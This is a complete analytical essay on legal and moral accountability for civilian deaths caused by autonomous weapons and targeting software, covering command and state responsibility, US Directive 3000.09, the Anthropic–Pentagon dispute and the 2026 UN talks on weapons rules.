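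A defence lawyer would reply that aiding normally requires a crime by somebody else, and the officer committed none. The prosecutor might instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent person, a form of liability recognized in the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer intended the crime, and few programmers who hide a bad test result intend anybody's death. Heller is right that this route exists, but it would probably lead to very few convictions.

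### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty for what their subordinates do. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures to stop it when they knew about it or had information that should have let them foresee it. The Rome Statute has a similar rule for crimes that a commander should have known about.

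This rule is more demanding than ordinary criminal law because it can punish a commander for failing to act on a warning. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, as Heller points out, and in the invented case nobody did. The program can't count as that subordinate because it can't commit a crime. The developer works for a company and is not normally under the commander's control.

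*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing a system could cause harm falls short of what the Rome Statute requires. It therefore rejects extending the rule by arguing that a commander who knows what a system can do should have known what it would do. A system that acts within seconds may also give the commander no warning before the harm occurs.

Heller is more convincing about crimes that somebody did commit. The Yugoslav tribunal held in another case that prosecutors of a commander need not name the person who committed the crime if they can show that the person belonged to a group under the commander's control. That ruling addresses the worry of critics of autonomous weapons that so many people are involved that nobody could identify the culprit, and therefore the culprit's commander.

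### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the state is responsible because one of its organs authorised the attack, so a claimant doesn't need to show that anyone controlled the machine at the moment of the strike.

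This suits the invented case better than criminal law does. Suppose the breakdown by setting was in an annex that the reviewer never opened. No single person knew enough to be guilty, but a claimant could argue that the state had the information and, by not using it, failed to take a feasible precaution. The same argument would apply to a real attack in which one office had recorded a change to a site and another attacked it using old data.

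State responsibility still requires a violation. If the state tested the program properly and the error was undetectable, the twelve deaths may be a lawful accident for which it owes nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts," which would make states answer for harm from autonomous weapons when no individual is criminally responsible.

Enforcement is the larger problem. *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an encyclopedia article, counts 175 states that had ratified the protocol by June 2025, not including the United States, Iran or Israel. The protocol set up a fact-finding commission, but unless both sides have accepted its authority in advance, the commission needs special consent to investigate an alleged grave breach. It can't publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. A family in the invented neighbourhood would therefore depend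 largely on the attacking state's willingness to investigate itself.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible. His premise was that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and they can't control the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commander accepted a risk by deploying the weapon but did not choose the victims, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. The machine can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

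Sparrow's argument concerns machines whose choices their makers can't predict. The program in the invented case isn't one of them, since its error came from test results that a person could have read. It would be unfair to blame the commander for that error, but fair to blame whoever reported only the totals. The argument applies more strongly to a weapon that keeps learning after its review.

Heller's main reply is that human soldiers leave the same responsibility gap. If an unexpected wind carries bombs into a civilian area, or a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, people die and nobody is guilty of a war crime. He therefore thinks critics should ask whether autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers do, and he expects that eventually they won't. He also argues that having many people involved can make accountability easier, because one person with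 guilty knowledge is enough to close the gap. Heller quotes the philosopher Vincent Müller, who holds that a principle allowing no responsibility gaps is "untenable in practice".

These replies show that the law already tolerates deaths for which nobody is guilty, but not that it should tolerate more of them. Sparrow's claim was also about ethics, not about what courts can do at present. Software makes the problem larger because a program that underestimates deaths in dense housing will repeat the mistake in every such attack until somebody notices, whereas a soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank makes the mistake once.

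In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter giving his personal views, Filler denies that the technology creates a gap. He argues that any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and that commanders who authorise a system they don't understand are responsible for authorising it. He compares them with a ship's captain who loses her command after her crew causes a collision, even though she was asleep. The comparison works for professional accountability, which is easier to impose than criminal guilt because it doesn't require a guilty mind. It also places heavy demands on a commander who couldn't see the developer's test results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also states that accountability can't be transferred to machines, but this rules out only the machine among Sparrow's three candidates and doesn't settle which person should answer.

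### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the wrong person may get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for a failure that the operator only partly controlled. As the person nearest the failure, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

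*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) applies this idea to military teams that use AI. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. "Cooked apples" are good people whose employers have put them in an impossible position, for example by expecting them to check recommendations without the time or information to do so. Devitt holds that people are morally to blame for a decision only if they knew the situation, were able to act and were free to decide. In her view, being misinformed excuses them unless they kept themselves uninformed.

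By this test, the weaponeer in the invented case is probably not to blame. That would change if the weaponeer had noticed that 60 people lived in the affected flats, thought a forecast of three deaths was surprisingly low, and decided not to ask about it.

One of Devitt's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had made the safety system less sensitive because it raised too many alarms. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the driver was looking at her phone. She was held criminally liable, but Uber was not. She was at fault, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road, but Uber had created a job in which a lapse of attention was likely.

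Her military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew and soldiers on the ground.

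Devitt suggests looking for crumple zones before a force uses a system. After an exercise, researchers would ask operators when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgment and capable of making the decision. If most weaponeers said they did not feel free to reject a forecast, the force would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. Researchers would need to check the answers against what the operators could actually do, because people can feel responsible for deaths they could not have prevented, or feel no responsibility for deaths they could have prevented.

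### Owners, logs and investigations

Criminal law was never meant to correct honest errors, so the armed forces have to handle most of the accountability themselves. They could start simply, by naming a person responsible for each important part of an estimate. In the invented case, one person would vouch for the number of people in the flats and another for the program's accuracy in dense housing. Trying to fill the second role would have exposed the problem, because nobody could honestly have vouched for that accuracy.

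This would also help meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires someone to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. But a named owner without the time to check or the power to refuse is only a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The decision to use the program in a new setting should therefore belong to someone senior enough to forbid it.

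Heller expects digital records to make deliberate crimes with autonomous weapons easier to prove. Filler recommends logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, but warns that tracing a decision is different from holding a person accountable for it. A log that records only the operator's clicks could make matters worse, since it would show that the weaponeer accepted the forecast in 40 seconds but not that 30 other forecasts were waiting. A log should also record the program's version, its inputs, any warnings on the screen, and each time somebody overrode or ignored one.

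Somebody then has to read the logs. Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary proceedings, but an honest error may not be a breach. A force that investigates only suspected crimes would therefore miss the fault in the invented program. After Hawija, a commander who had not seen hard evidence of civilian harm reported that he did not suspect any such harm.

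A large difference between forecast and result would be a better trigger for an investigation, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Suppose a force plans 40 attacks in dense housing, and each kills nine more people than the program forecasts. If investigators withdraw the program after the third attack, the error will have led to 27 unforeseen deaths, compared with 360 if nobody checks forecasts against results.

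Investigators would learn more if staff could report their own honest mistakes without automatic punishment, but bereaved families might see this as letting people escape blame. A force can reduce this conflict by keeping any disciplinary case separate from the inquiry into what went wrong, and by telling the families what that inquiry found.

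## National policy and the international negotiations

A government's own policy largely determines whether its forces test their software separately in dense housing or name an owner for each estimate. The law of war covers autonomous weapons as it covers any others, but states have not agreed on specific rules for them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The United States has a detailed public policy on autonomy in weapons and is one of the main opponents of a binding treaty.

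### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Paul Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), this was the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original.

The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets once someone activates it. For example, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks for it to attack, but autonomous if the operator sets it to attack any tank of a certain model, even if the operator can override it.

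Under the directive, a homing missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that it will find only the selected targets. Somebody therefore has to estimate what else might be in the missile's view, and the directive sets no limit on the chance that the missile will find another target.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version, like the first, doesn't clarify this phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to remove ambiguity. The phrase is vague for a practical reason, since a ship's gun that must stop a missile in seconds calls for a different amount of judgment from a weapon that searches a road for lorries. But a standard broad enough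 to cover every weapon gives designers no specific requirements to build to.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the system will perform and which are left to the operator. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the armed services must certify that operators have trained on it.

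Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check that the weapon's design and planned use account for the risks to people and things that are not targets. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. This is close to the limited approval, "version 3, outside dense housing", that would have protected the weaponeer in the invented case.

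Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences, such as Phalanx, that protect ships, bases or vehicles from sudden attack and fire only at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so CAPTOR, the deep-water mine that released torpedoes at submarines, would presumably fall outside it. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has taken part in armed drone operations in other countries.

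The directive's definitions also depend on lethality estimates. An "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable harm to civilians, and designers must reduce the chance of one to "acceptable levels", which need not be the lowest possible. To apply that test, an official needs a forecast of the harm and a view about how much is acceptable.

### Why targeting software mostly falls outside it

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that recommends targets or munitions to a staff is not a weapon, so under the directive it needs no senior review and doesn't have to meet the "appropriate levels" standard. The exclusion doesn't cover software inside a weapon, which may also suggest or rank targets for an operator. Such software makes the weapon semi-autonomous, so the weapon must meet the directive's testing rules but still needs no senior review.

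As a result, a weapon that chooses among ten lorries normally needs approval from senior officials twice, while a program that proposes 1,000 targets an hour needs none under this policy. The distinction makes sense if the person who approves each proposal really checks it, but much less sense if that person has only 20 seconds to do so.

Other policies do apply to such programs, including targeting doctrine and six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. GAO, the audit office of Congress, published a survey on the tenets on 14 October 2026. NPR described it in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ. GAO questioned ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. The ten included tools that identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions.

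Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Monitoring matters because a force can find a faulty forecast only by comparing forecasts with results. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations, which may be a good sign, because a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any.

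Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The finding on staff is firmer because it doesn't depend on the sample. The office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to define more clearly the duties of the office in charge of AI oversight and to deal with the staff shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October.

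The tenets are also only a memo, as the GAO director who led the review pointed out. The current leadership has other priorities. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### New doctrine and an order to update the directive

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition is from 2018. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, found a new chapter on the future of targeting, which suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It holds commanders responsible for the "priorities,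 effects, and timing" of attacks whatever tools they use.

The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't by itself authorise any weapon. Directive 3000.09 already allowed weapons that act first while a person monitors them, subject to senior review unless an exemption applies. In April, official doctrine began describing a move toward such weapons as likely.

In June the president ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required a review every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. An officer could meet that definition without approving individual attacks. The memorandum leaves open whether the new directive should keep the "appropriate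 levels" standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), which dates the memorandum to 5 June, thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a new directive, although the Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the doctrine.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems. Congress will have a more direct say in this command because creating it requires legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge want it to begin operating by October 2027. They wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary could delegate the authority he already has. Legislation is also a limited safeguard, since the administration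 cut most of the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm even though Congress had written the centre for civilian protection into law.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed over who may limit what military AI does. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, reportedly until they could phase it out.

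Anthropic's stated reason was that even the most advanced AI was still too unreliable to run such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that nobody yet had the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers. Bloomberg reported that the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

The June memorandum sets out the government's position without naming Anthropic. It requires contracts or other means to prevent any company from blocking, disabling, degrading or secretly modifying an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The stated reasons are that supply must not fail in a conflict and that authority over the armed forces runs through elected leaders and the chain of command. Crowell & Moring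 interprets the memorandum as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The government has a strong case against sudden withdrawal. A staff that plans around a program could lose its forecasts in the middle of a battle if the supplier switched it off, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Anthropic's argument is about evidence, and it is strongest for uses that nobody has tested. The memorandum requires reliability and rigorous testing, so the two sides partly agree on what a system must achieve, but they disagree about who decides whether it has. A contract could guarantee supply and still rule out particular uses until the model passes an agreed test, though the government might still object if the company helped to judge the result.

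OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The agreement's reported wording bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The scope of that ban depends on the policy. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but does not use the phrase "human control", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Varella, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, concludes that binding international rules should define human control, so that the limits don't depend on whether a company is willing to refuse.

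### What the UN draft asks for

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it.

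These measures work only if somebody has made a sound estimate first:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Estimate it depends on |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Expected civilian harm across all the strikes the weapon might make |
| Limits on the types of target | How often civilian objects match the target profile |
| Limits on duration and area | How many people and civilian objects will come within the weapon's reach |
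| Limits on the number of engagements | Expected harm from each engagement |
| No significant change to the mission's settings without a human | The estimates made at activation, which hold only for those settings |
| Deactivation or self-destruction in good time | How much harm the weapon could do before anyone noticed |

In the earlier search for military lorries, a one-hour limit kept the chance of a wrong match at about 18%, assuming the weapon wrongly matched 1% of civilian vehicles. If the true error rate is 3%, the same limit allows a 46% chance, and the commander would have to cut the search to about 20 minutes to return to 18%. A commander who relied on the wrong figure would have set the limits on area, duration and type of target called for in the draft, and still have misjudged the weapon's effects.

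The draft partly addresses this by asking states to test their weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them and reduce automation bias. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate or specify how certain an estimate must be. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because an error rate that is harmless at sea could be disastrous on a busy road. But without any figure, two states could apply the same clause and accept very different risks.

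Much of the draft resembles Directive 3000.09. Both require limits on time and area, a way to switch the weapon off, testing and legal review. They also make nearly the same distinction between a particular group of targets and a class of targets, which the American rule illustrates with a formation of tanks and a model of tank. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day of the experts' final session that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A category within which the weapon chooses doesn't qualify.

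The draft differs from the directive in its details. It calls for states to limit the types of target and the number of engagements, which the directive leaves to the commander's intentions and the reviewers, and it uses the word "control".

The draft is also narrower than the directive, which includes semi-autonomous weapons, because it covers only those that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Neither text covers a system such as Maven, which presents targets for officers to approve. Neither would therefore have applied to the use of Maven before the school strike at Minab if, as the Pentagon maintains, people made the decision to attack.

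### How the paragraph on human control changed

Delegations disagreed over the word "control" when the experts met in March 2026. Some objected that the idea doesn't appear in the existing law of war. The United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards suit this century's problems, not whether the words appear in older treaties.

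The American wording has some support in court decisions, which hold commanders responsible for what they could reasonably have expected. But good faith is a state of mind, and in the hypothetical attack on the command post, the commander relied in good faith on a forecast of three deaths, and twelve people died. "Care" might have required somebody to check how the program had performed in dense housing, though the wording doesn't specify how much care or whose. The draft's version is more demanding because it requires the people responsible to be able to anticipate and limit the effects.

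The number of states that supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the draft grew from just over 40 to more than 70 during that week. A new version followed in July, and the ICRC welcomed it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Paragraph 36 now covered human judgement and control, with four specific measures. Another paragraph required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

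The July version also dropped a clause from the December text that would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects, which the ICRC reads as objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted the clause restored because a bus or lorry that soldiers have borrowed can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. For lethality estimates, this omission matters more than most of the wording changes, because the clause would have removed a source of error that no calculation at activation can fully account for.

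The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. Neither proposal would have been easy to agree on in a group that works by consensus.

The argument about "control" continued into the final session. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36 and to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". If only the judgment has to be human, a state could argue that software may exercise the control.

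Both ideas were still in the text on the last day, when Turkey formally stated how it interpreted them. It said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, for example to navigate or protect itself. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drones that a UN panel reported in Libya, also said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data.

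Turkey's position is close to the American one in substance. Both governments allow a person to set limits before launch and resist making "control" a new legal duty. The British government, by contrast, has promised to keep its weapons under human control, although using the word "control" doesn't guarantee a stricter practice.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

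The conference gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a political declaration that no court would enforce.

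More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block one. The Ukrainian article *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026), based on reports from The Guardian and Associated Press, describes Russia as obstructing stricter limits by dragging out the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which uses many drones in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

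Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that the path to one was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

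Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty before autonomous weapons became entrenched in military practice. The groups said that, after years of discussion, states already knew which elements a treaty needed. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get weapons that target people unless states prohibited them. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories whose weapons might reach them. The ICRC's main legal argument is that a treaty should go beyond the existing law of war by adding limits that a commander can apply, such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

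Opponents argue that existing law is enough. Turkey told the experts that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that any document should record only points of agreement among states. American government documents suggest another reason to oppose binding rules. The June memorandum describes competitors who are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and according to the new doctrine, the speed of war may require full autonomy. A government that believes this has an interest in avoiding rules that its rivals might sign and ignore. Press accounts of Russia's role describe its tactics more than its reasons.

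The fear of cheating is reasonable, because an inspector could hardly tell from a drone's hardware whether its software is allowed to choose targets. But this fear is a better argument for working on verification than for having no rules, since the same governments already accept unverified duties, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The claim that existing law is enough is harder to defend for states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed written duties to verify targets and minimise civilian harm. Neither the United States nor Turkey is a party to it, and Turkey told the experts that accepting the text did not mean that the wording reflected customary law binding on every state. American instructions repeat the proportionality rule, but a government can rewrite its own instructions, as the United States is now doing with its directive. A protocol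 would bind a government that joined until it withdrew.

The CCW's consensus rule gives the same few states a veto over the legal status of whatever the experts produce by 2028. The other states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and adopt it by vote. They would probably get stricter limits that way, but several of the countries most likely to build and use the weapons might stay out.
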